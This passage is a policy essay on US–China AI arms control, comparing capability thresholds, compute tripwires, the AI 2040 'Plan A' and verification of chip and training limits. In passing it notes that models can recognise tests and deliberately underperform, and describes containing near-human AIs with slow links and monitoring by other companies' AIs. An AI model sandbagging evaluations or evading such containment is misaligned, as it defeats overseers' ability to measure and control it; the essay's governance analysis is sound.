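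The threshold can also change over time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when developers create AIs above a specified capability level. Under that definition, a capability limit can schedule when developers may create more capable AIs instead of banning them permanently.

### How to write a threshold

Negotiators would start by naming the abilities. The usual candidates are helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems, automating AI research and escaping human control. Biological weapons are probably the easiest to agree on, because both governments fear terrorists. Hacking is harder to agree on, because both want that ability for themselves.

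Companies already write capability thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a lower threshold for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. The lower one specifies a person and a task, which testers can reproduce, but whether a model helps "significantly" is largely a matter of judgment.

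The parties then need tests of what a model can do. Written questions are easy to give, but a model may answer questions about theory correctly without being much help at a laboratory bench. A better test is to give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory work, let only one group use the model, and compare how many in each group finish.

The trigger level turns "significantly" into a number. The parties might agree that a model crosses the threshold if it doubles the novices' success rate from 10% to 20%. With 50 people in each group, testers would expect 5 successes without the model and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect a doubling reliably, they would need about 200 people in each group, which would make the test slow and expensive.

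The two governments would also have to agree on who runs the tests. Neither would trust the other's companies to test their own models, and they might not trust each other's officials either. A joint team is the obvious choice, but each side would probably want to keep some of its questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Questions about hacking could also reveal which security weaknesses a government knows about.

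When a model should be tested depends on the ability in question. Testing before release may be enough for biological weapons, if the developer keeps the model secure until then. Testing at that point is too late for AI research, because a company could use a model to build its successor without ever releasing it. The parties would have to test for this ability during training and before any internal use.

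Finally, the agreement has to specify what a developer must do once a model crosses a threshold. A company that crosses one of its own thresholds usually adds safeguards and carries on. A treaty could forbid release, halt further training or require the developer to delete the model. These options differ greatly in breakout time. A developer that keeps the finished model can break the agreement by running it. Deletion would force the developer to train the model again, which would take the laggard far longer than the leader.

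### What tests can miss

A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model may fail a task it is capable of if the testers ask in the wrong way. Some models can also recognize a test and deliberately underperform. After a model's release, users can get more out of it by giving it more time to think, better tools or specialized data. A model that tested below the threshold in January could therefore cross it in June without further training.

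Testers also can't measure an ability until a model has it, so by the time they find a violation, the forbidden model exists and someone can steal it. Scher and colleagues chose compute limits for their draft largely for this reason.

Disputes over capability scores are also harder to settle than disputes over chip counts. Inspectors can recount chips, but two honest teams can give the same model different scores because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Teams may also be dishonest, since when the leader's model is near the threshold and the laggard's is not, the laggard gains if the leader's model is found dangerous.

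The parties could let either side's testers stop a model. Suppose each team misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous models would get past both teams, but together the teams would wrongly stop almost 10% of safe models. In practice, both teams might miss the same hidden ability, in which case more than 1% of dangerous models would get through.

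### Compute as a tripwire

Supporters of capability limits can answer part of this by using compute to decide which models to test. A training run above a certain size would trigger tests, and the results would determine whether it could continue. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for a single project to build artificial general intelligence. Staff would have to report at regular intervals, when training passes set amounts of compute, and when they detect a worrying ability. Development would halt at defined levels of risk, and developers would need to make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, before moving to the next stage.

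The main advantage is that mistakes in the compute number do less harm. A tripwire set too low causes an unnecessary test, rather than banning a harmless model as a ceiling would. Governments can therefore set a tripwire well below the level they fear. They also don't need a perfect way to compare chips, because a 14% error in converting Huawei chips to Nvidia chips hardly matters when the tripwire has a hundredfold margin.

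Repeated tests also reduce the problem of late results. If the first test comes at 10^24 FLOP and another follows each time the total doubles, a run would need about seven more tests to reach 10^26. A model could then receive up to twice the compute at which it became dangerous before anyone noticed. Testing after every 25% increase would cut the maximum overshoot from 100% to 25% but require about 21 tests after the first. Nobody could run a trial with 400 novices at each one, so most tests would have to be quick and automated, with the slower trials saved for models close to the threshold.

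The tripwire goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP now and the tripwire is 10^24, threefold annual improvement in efficiency would use up the margin in a little over four years. Some models could get under it sooner through distillation, the training of a small model on a stronger model's outputs. This is a good reason to also test at regular intervals, and to test any model that seems unexpectedly capable.

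A tripwire also requires some of the inspection that a capability threshold seemed to avoid. Inspectors have to know where the large clusters are and roughly how much training each one does. But they don't have to agree on each country's total or decide what share it deserves.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a capability limit is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out on July 9, 2026. The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit whose earlier scenario, AI 2027, had a race to superintelligence ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its new scenario describes, year by year, how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call this Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives the timeline:

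| Year in the scenario | What the governments do |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Agree to a deal, trace existing chips and pause all new training runs, while existing models keep running |
| 2030 | Restart AI research, in public and under inspection |
| 2030–2035 | Let capabilities rise gradually to the level of top human experts |
| 2035 | Pause once AI matches or surpasses top experts in every field |
| 2040 | Carefully resume progress toward superintelligence |

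The plan first requires companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to declare their chips. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two governments then tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and they station inspectors in the factories. They also move nearly all existing chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

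The monitoring equipment for those data centers would take a year or two to get ready, which is one reason to begin with a simple pause. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with one of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

Inspectors would not find everything. In the scenario, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. The 2,800 figure implies a world stock of about 280 million H100-equivalents by then, and 1% of that is 2.8 million, more than China's total stock today. Under a ceiling as low as MIRI's, a country hiding that much compute could soon have the best model in the world. Plan A tolerates cheating better because the permitted models keep improving, so a secret project would struggle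 to keep up with the open ones. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's calculation that a country hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Companies would have to publish almost all their AI research, while customers' use of the models would stay private. Rivals and outside experts could then see how developers trained each leading model, which should make disputed test scores easier to settle. Dozens of companies in many countries would also catch up with the leaders. But publishing research also spreads better training methods, which would help anyone with a hidden cluster. The proposal would therefore steer progress toward larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because a government can switch off a data center but can't take back an algorithm once it has spread.

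The capability ceiling is the central term. Both countries raise it at the same time and rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. Each government regulates its own companies and can check the other's, with no single world regulator. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

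The proposal sets the ceiling near the top human level in the belief that people could still contain AIs of that ability without fully trusting them. The models would run in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies would monitor them. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. Researchers would use the pause to work on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend, and the pause could continue past 2040 if they had not succeeded.

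The authors don't want to keep the ceiling low indefinitely, partly because they doubt the agreement would last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 and that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. Better chips and methods would also eventually let people train dangerous models on the kind of hardware a university owns, and inspectors could not find every such machine.

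### The numerical limits inside Plan A

Even this plan combines capability limits with limits on hardware. According to Hamamoto, the parties agree to split the world's compute and robots, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else. China would have 57% as much compute as the United States, compared with about 13% today. That is close to the 60% ratio in battleships that Japan accepted in 1922, but the terms are far more generous to China, relative to where it started, than they were to Japan.

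The split serves a purpose that a capability ceiling can't, because even when both countries have models of the same quality, the economy of the one with more chips can grow faster. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in a decade. The proposal would also limit each country's growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute permits.

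The plan lets compute grow far beyond present levels. World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, about 3,000 times the stock at the start of 2026 and roughly where today's growth rate of 2.6 times a year would lead without any agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this stores up compute for a much faster race if the deal fails. That risk is the reason for the proposal to destroy the new data centers if the deal does fail.

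### The authors' odds

The authors think Plan A is unlikely to happen. Five of them put the chance at 3% to 15%, according to Hamamoto, and all five think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely outcome, at 25% to 50%. Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5% to 20%, but that covers Plan A "or something like it".

They also doubt that such a deal would hold. One of them puts the risk that an international slowdown collapses or is badly weakened within five years at roughly 35% to 40%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that Washington would accept the terms at all.

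They still favor trying because they think the alternative is more dangerous. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the governments attempt Plan A from early 2029, and 25% if they race. Under the rule used earlier for a common ceiling, *d* is then 0.47, and almost no lead is worth that much added risk. The estimates are guesses, as Lifland says himself.

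Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario has the order wrong. He told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already adopted a good version of the rules at home. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as one option for domestic rules, letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would limit capability without requiring a test, since inspectors would need only the date training ended. If both countries adopted the rule, a country six months ahead would keep its lead, because its nine-month-old models would still be six months ahead of the other's.

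## The case against any numerical limit

Some critics think Washington should refuse any limit on compute, however well drafted, and only hold talks. That is close to present policy. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither step restrains development or comes with verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding, rather than arms control.

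### AI as a general-purpose technology

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They point out that an inspector would find the same inventory whether a model was preparing legal documents, writing phishing emails or helping to design proteins. In their view, the two countries are competing over industrial inputs: compute, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. They think inspections and ceilings cannot work on computing time, model weights or engineering talent.

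The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe make a more careful version of this argument in *Dual Use Deception*. They sort technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armies and economies use them. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Inspectors need to go inside an enrichment plant, for example, because it can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's forces. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, so Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their framework and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

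The difficulty of telling civilian from military uses is mainly an argument against rules about purpose, such as a ban on military AI. A cap on single training runs doesn't require anyone to know what a model is for. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, a larger run breaks it whether the model is civilian or military. A cap on national chip stocks requires even less knowledge of how the chips are used. Both caps also restrict harmless civilian work, which is a serious drawback, but that doesn't make them impossible to check. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which also builds on Vaynman and Volpe, identifies compute as the most promising input for separating civilian from military development.

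The risk that inspections will expose secrets is harder to answer. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Inspectors could learn how fast a country can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. This is a bigger problem for a cap on run size than for a cap on chip stocks. Counting chips requires access to the building and an inventory, but checking that no run was too large may also require data on how heavily the chips are working, how they connect and what they are computing.

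### Who gains from slowing down

Dodge and Hochberg also distrust China's motives. Because China is behind in models and hardware, they think it gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. They expect China to cheat, while American companies obey because US courts enforce treaties.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, opposes a deal now for almost the opposite reason. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, describes a Chinese government that is extremely skeptical of arms control. Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of that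 crisis, Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing.

The argument that China would welcome limits and the argument that it would oppose them could both be right, about different rules. A laggard that only wanted to slow its rival would gladly sign a common ceiling of 26, which would not hold it back in the first year. A freeze at 75 and 10 is much closer to what the Chinese strategists warn about. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom expert whom Qi quotes, reverses Dodge and Hochberg's accusation, saying that a country that is finding it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down.

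Dodge and Hochberg also warn that technology shared for civilian use can end up in weapons programs. This applies only to deals that share technology, such as one that gives the laggard extra room to grow along with chip sales. "Atoms for Peace", which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, spread nuclear materials and training for civilian use, and some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programs.

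The worry about unequal enforcement applies to all five rules. Inspections can let each side rely less on the other's courts, but they don't remove the imbalance. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, but these would probably work better in the United States, where an engineer can report a violation to the press and has some legal protection.

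### Open exit and hidden cheating

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, also published before the May summit, recommends talking but signing nothing. It warns of two ways a treaty can fail. Japan openly left the Washington naval system in 1934, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street expects an AI treaty to be open to both kinds of failure. It argues that no count of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tracks the model's abilities, and that a research program that complies looks the same as one that doesn't.

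The naval example is weak, because by 1936 the United States had not built up to its treaty limits. The biological example is better evidence, but the Biological Weapons Convention has never had a standing inspection system. The example therefore shows the danger of signing a ban that nobody can check, and supporters of compute limits want to avoid that too.

The point about parameters doesn't apply to the main proposals, which count chips or FLOP. The point about research is stronger. Two teams looking for better training methods do look alike from outside, which is a problem for the research restrictions in MIRI's draft. The point also counts against capability thresholds, since honest testers can disagree about what a model can do. It is much weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of specialized chips, fast connections between those chips, power and cooling.

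### What inspectors can check

Scher and Thiergart say governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. To track new chips, they would rely on the few companies that make and package them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips would both work even under a low limit, although lower limits are more expensive to enforce. If inspectors could not resolve their doubts about a site, they could have its power cut.

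Finding existing undeclared chips is harder, and gets harder as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A separate search of public sources for large sites found the buildings that house about 15% of the chips. Governments with inspectors and intelligence services should do better, but they would still have to accept some uncertainty about the starting inventory.

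Scher and Thiergart suggest a form of accounting to check that a declared site has not carried out a forbidden run. The operator records what its chips did, and inspectors verify the record, for example by re-running a sample of the work. Some chip-hours can go unexplained, as long as they are too few for a forbidden run.

The limit determines how complete the account has to be. The earlier example of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours.

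| Limit on one run (FLOP) | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the site's 90-day total | Share inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 million | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3% | 97% |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 32% | 68% |
| 10^27 | 694 million | More than the site has | None in that period |

R Street's claim that nobody could tell compliance from cheating is therefore nearly true for a limit of 10^24 but much too strong for one of 10^26. Inspectors don't need this kind of accounting to enforce a cap on stocks of chips, but they do need a reliable count of every chip.

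Researchers are also working on ways to check a site while revealing less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspecting side record timestamped digital fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data center. The operator could later show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. The method covers only clusters inspectors already know about.

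Most of these techniques are not ready, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to need years of research and development. Singer, interviewed alongside Leicht, calls the science of verification "nascent". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It cites an assessment that the strictest level of auditing, which combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

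Better technology would not settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley uses this case to show that governments choose such numbers politically. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. He also expects progress in AI to both help and hinder verification, because a system that is better at spotting violations would also be better at extracting secrets from the same data. Governments might then allow less access.

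The agreement Daley analyzes has no ceiling. Each side would declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, which would give warning of a rival's progress. This avoids the objection to limits, but a side that objects to being watched could still object, because the agreement needs much of the inspection that a cap needs. Daley also thinks a leader would refuse if it expected its lead to become decisive.

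### Export controls as the alternative

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to act alone. They would restrict China's access to chips, cloud computing, software, chip designs and skilled people. McGuire calls for "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls, alongside a dialogue limited to safety.

But the general-purpose argument counts against export controls too. Officials enforcing them have to decide which chips are AI chips, measure their performance and track where they go. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales even sets a numerical cap. If chip counts were no guide to a country's AI power, there would be little point in denying China chips. Dodge and Hochberg believe compute matters, since they list it first among the inputs the two countries are competing over. Their real objection is to limits that also bind the United States and depend on China's cooperation.

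Export controls have practical advantages over a treaty. They don't require China's consent or Chinese inspectors in American data centers, and they can be useful even when some buyers evade them. Dodge and Hochberg concede that enforcement is poor, citing fraud charges in Singapore over diverted servers and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. But in the 75-to-10 example, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute comes to about 3.3 units, which still leaves the leader far ahead.

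A cap on stocks could still work despite a similar error. If the laggard had a limit of 25 units and secretly held another 3.3, it would be 13% over, and the leader would still have more than two and a half times as much. A very low cap on training runs would not work with that much undeclared compute. The claim that cheating would ruin any agreement is therefore much too broad.

McGuire is open to a later deal. His *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September, calls a deal "extremely unlikely today" but recommends steps to make one more likely. He thinks tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, after which Beijing would accept restrictions in return for even modest limits on the United States. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, gives this view some historical support,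 writing that past strategic arms deals between two countries came either at parity or after one side concluded that it couldn't win the competition. Japan came to that conclusion in the five-power talks of 1921 and 1922.

The delay would leave both countries without any limit for many months, though. A lead measured in time grows by at most one month per month, and only if the follower makes no progress. Going from a lead of eight months to 18 would take at least 10 months, and reaching 24 would take at least 16. If export controls halved China's rate of progress, the same gains would take 20 and 32 months. A leader two years ahead might also see less reason to accept a limit.

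McGuire's views on verification are also in some tension. He says any agreement today would be "impossible to verify", but expects China to comply with a later one because superior American models would help Washington detect violations. If so, the obstacle is partly a lack of American leverage and tools, and better inspections could provide some of what he hopes to gain from a longer lead.

### Limits as containment

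Critics of Washington see its pressure on China as the problem. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that researchers first proposed governing AI through compute to prevent misuse by anyone, and that American officials then turned it into a way to slow China. According to the essay, this has blocked progress on international safety rules, which can't work without China, and has raised the risk of war. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to human-level AI using chips from Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have.

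The essay is less convincing when it says that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection to the country's military. Even if that is true, an army could use a general-purpose model built by a civilian company. The essay's account of how China sees the controls is more persuasive, and it matters for every rule that starts from present holdings. China had fewer chips in 2026 partly because Washington had spent four years denying them. A freeze, or a ratio based on today's stocks, would write the effect of those controls into a treaty. This objection applies less to a common ceiling, or to extra room for the country that is behind, provided that China can buy or make the chips to use its allowance.

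Like R Street, the essay recommends a bilateral dialogue on advanced AI, but it also recommends easing some export controls to support the dialogue, such as those on chips for running finished models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any trade of chips for safety promises, and McGuire would keep export controls off the agenda. At the two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who wanted to discuss the export controls.

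## What to count: training runs, national stocks or chip production

The effect of a freeze or a common ceiling depends heavily on whether the two governments limit the size of each training run, the national stock of chips, or each year's chip production. This table shows the two countries' stocks after a year if the leader starts with 75 units, the laggard starts with 10, and unrestricted compute grows 2.6-fold.

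| Rule | Applied to training runs | Applied to production | Applied to stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 195 / 26 | 121 / 16 | 75 / 10 |
| Equal limits | 195 / 26 | 81 / 16 | 40 / 26 |

At that growth rate, the leader added about 46 units in the past year and the laggard about 6. A production freeze lets each add as much again the next year. The equal limits in the second row are 6 units a year for production and 40 units for stocks. Equal production keeps the gap at 65 units, but after a year the ratio falls from 7.5 to 1 to about 5 to 1. A limit on training runs has no effect on stocks under any of the rules.

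### What a limit on training runs leaves free

A limit on training runs stops developers from putting more than a set amount of compute into one model. It restricts the step toward superintelligence that worries people most, and it has little effect on ordinary customers. But it leaves two activities unrestricted, and both favor the leader. Developers can still run any number of small experiments, which is how they find better training methods, and companies and armies can still run as many copies of existing models as their chips allow.

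The agreement also has to define a training run. After the main stage of training, developers usually train a model further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems. If the limit covered only the main stage, they could shift compute to this post-training, which is why MIRI's draft limits it separately. A finished model can also do better on hard problems if it uses more compute on each answer, which a limit on training doesn't prevent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on the main stage, but Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may later need to limit post-training and the use of models as well.

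A developer could split a training run among many sites, such as twenty data centers with 5,000 chips each instead of one cluster of 100,000. Scher and Thiergart expect a government that secretly broke a ban to train this way, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. The possibility of split runs is also a reason to track chips from the factory instead of looking for suspicious buildings.

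Splitting a training run across sites is still difficult. The largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This may be weak evidence of what a government could do, though, because companies that can legally train in one place have little reason to spread the work out.

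Governments could instead limit the share of compute that goes to research and training. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that leading AI companies use perhaps half of their compute this way. He suggests requiring them to use 20% for research and training and 80% for serving customers, which he guesses would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data center was doing.

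Kokotajlo suggests this as a rule for the United States, but two governments could both adopt it. Unlike a limit on single runs, it would restrict experiments. It would still favor the leader, since 20% of the leader's 75 units is 15, more than the laggard's entire stock.

### Limits on stocks and ordinary business

A limit on national stocks restricts training, experiments, commercial use and military use together, because they all need chips. It also affects a great deal of business unrelated to frontier AI.

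Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents capacity to outside customers and also serves Google's own models. By outside estimates, about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025 went to the systems that choose what users see, including ads. Other chips run smaller companies' models or do work in fields such as biology and robotics.

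A freeze on stocks could hurt these businesses long before it stopped the leading developers from growing, because the developers could outbid other users for existing chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If the American stock stayed at 75% of the world's and the two companies took over all of it, they could roughly quadruple their compute, which is about how much OpenAI's has recently grown each year. Compute can also change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

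So a stock freeze might do little to slow frontier training in its first year, while making computing more expensive for everyone else. Governments that want to stop dangerous training soon would also need a limit on runs. *Article VII* of the annotated draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website describes a choice between ensuring that nobody has the hardware and ensuring that nobody uses it to develop superintelligence, and takes the second approach by monitoring use.

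A stock limit also requires a definition of an AI chip, because a country at its limit would have a reason to buy whatever the definition left out. Phones and laptops are the obvious devices to exclude. Kokotajlo thinks about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centers. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is more than any government could use in secret.

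Consumer devices could matter more if the world made many more of them. If output were heading for about twice today's level, Plan A would have governments introduce tradable permits for consumer chips, require designs that can't train AI, or both. At current growth rates, output would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

Consumer devices matter sooner under a strict limit on training runs. If the agreement banned runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, a violation might require only one in every 10,000 to 20,000 phones and computers, assuming they worked together equally well. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis and say more research is needed on whether such chips could be used to break an agreement.

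### Production limits and breakout time

A limit on chip production works slowly because it leaves existing chips in use, but inspectors have only a few factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could halt production if they had to, and that nobody could now build a secret factory able to make frontier AI chips. Yet of the eight proposals they compare, only MIRI's draft and *Building the Pause Button* include a cap on production.

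The cap would have to apply to the country that acquires the chips, not the country where the factory is. TSMC makes most American companies' AI chips in Taiwan, so a limit on factories in the United States would hardly slow the growth of the American stock of chips.

Chip factories matter more than chips in the long run. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI* points out that AI chips typically last only a few years, while the capacity to make them can supply new ones for many years. The draft treaty is therefore stricter about sales of chip-making equipment than about sales of chips.

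Production also largely determines breakout time. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary Epoch AI published in September, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year. They expect Huawei to make a quarter as many chips, and its main new chip has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300.

Epoch AI's full report estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its output would be only 6% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put the ratio at 4% for 2026 and expected it to fall to 2% in 2027, although it assumed Huawei would make more chips than Epoch AI now expects.

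Suppose two countries each hold 40 units of compute under a common ceiling, and one can produce 25 units a year while the other can produce 1. At constant production, a country with stock *S* and annual production *p* doubles its stock in *S*/*p* years. If the agreement ends, the first country needs 40/25 = 1.6 years to double its stock, and the second needs 40 years. If both start building on the same day, the first has twice as much compute as the second after about 1.7 years.

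Equal stocks therefore don't give the two countries equal security unless the agreement also limits production. The country that started behind could spend years reaching parity, then lose it within months if the agreement collapsed.

Actual production is also much larger than in this example. If one unit is 200,000 H100-equivalents, Nvidia's output this year is about 115 units and Huawei's is about 4.4. A country that received all of Nvidia's output could double a stock of 40 units in about four months, while one that relied on Huawei alone would need nine years.

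But comparing Nvidia with Huawei is not the same as comparing the United States with China, because Nvidia sells to buyers around the world and both countries also get chips from other sources. Huawei still depends partly on foreign components. Epoch AI expects it to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year, and estimates that with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

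Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and a war over the island could end the agreement and cut off most of the leader's new chips at the same time. Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, so its production might suffer less. In that case the leader could not count on its advantage in breakout time.

If each country obeyed a limit of 1 new unit a year, both would need 40 years to double their stocks. But a leader that kept its suppliers' factories ready could quickly go back to adding 25 a year. To lengthen breakout time, the agreement would have to limit factories and their equipment as well as chip deliveries. The leader would lose far more current output than the laggard, but a limit on new factories would stop the laggard from building an industry to match the leader's.

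### Compute stored up during a deal

Limiting training while chip production continues also lets compute accumulate, which would allow a faster race if the deal fails. Forethought raised this objection to Plan A in July 2026. It is mainly concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation quickly builds a more capable one.

Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses Plan A's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as at the start. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

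Much less compute would build up during a shorter deal. By the same estimate, one year of 2.6-fold growth would make an intelligence explosion about twice as fast, and three years about seven times as fast. A one-year limit on training runs might therefore be safe enough without a limit on chips, but a ten-year limit probably would not be.

Algorithms can accumulate too. Companies would publish even those that regulators considered too dangerous to use, and a government that broke the deal could start using them immediately. Forethought acknowledges that none of this matters much if a race today would almost certainly end in extinction. It matters much more if the risk is around 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion.

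*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives reasons to let compute grow anyway. Researchers will need more capable AIs to help with safety work, and building them with more compute helps secret projects less than building them with better algorithms. Extra compute also lets developers use safer methods that would otherwise be too inefficient.

To deal with the stored-up compute, the plan proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could move to seize the other's sites, and the staff there would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that designers could also make the chips stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. Each side would keep a smaller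 reserve in "cold storage", in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal.

Friedman objects that sites this vulnerable could invite a pre-emptive attack, seizure or sabotage, or that a false alarm could lead someone to destroy them. These data centers are deliberately left exposed, whereas nuclear forces deter partly because enough of them would survive a first strike to retaliate.

It would also be unclear when to act. A critic of the AI Futures Project plan points out that experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Either government might destroy the other's compute over an unrelated dispute, especially if its own economy depended less on AI.

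Forethought worries most that a government would not go through with the destruction. The plan requires the injured side to be willing to strike, knowing that it will lose its own data centers in return, whereas nuclear deterrence works if neither side strikes. The injured side would also have to destroy chip factories, or the violator could soon rebuild. The violator might already have copied its best models to a safe place.

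The two sides would also have unequal reasons to carry out the threat. Forethought puts the American share of the cold storage at 80% and China's at 8%, a far more unequal split than Plan A's eventual division of the world's compute. If China punished an American violation, it would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The United States would have an incentive to carry out the threat, because destroying everything built since the deal would restore its old lead. China could reasonably fear that a future American president would look for an excuse to do so.

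Kokotajlo answers that destruction should hurt whoever starts it so much that no government would do it over a tariff. He concedes that destruction could still lead to a world war, but thinks this is less likely than if the two countries had to bomb data centers on each other's territory.

Forethought leans toward the opposite of Plan A: banning new compute and new chip factories, and letting AI improve slowly through software. Governments can allow more data centers later if that proves safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy ones they had already built. But better software can leak, and software progress may produce models whose reasoning people can't read.

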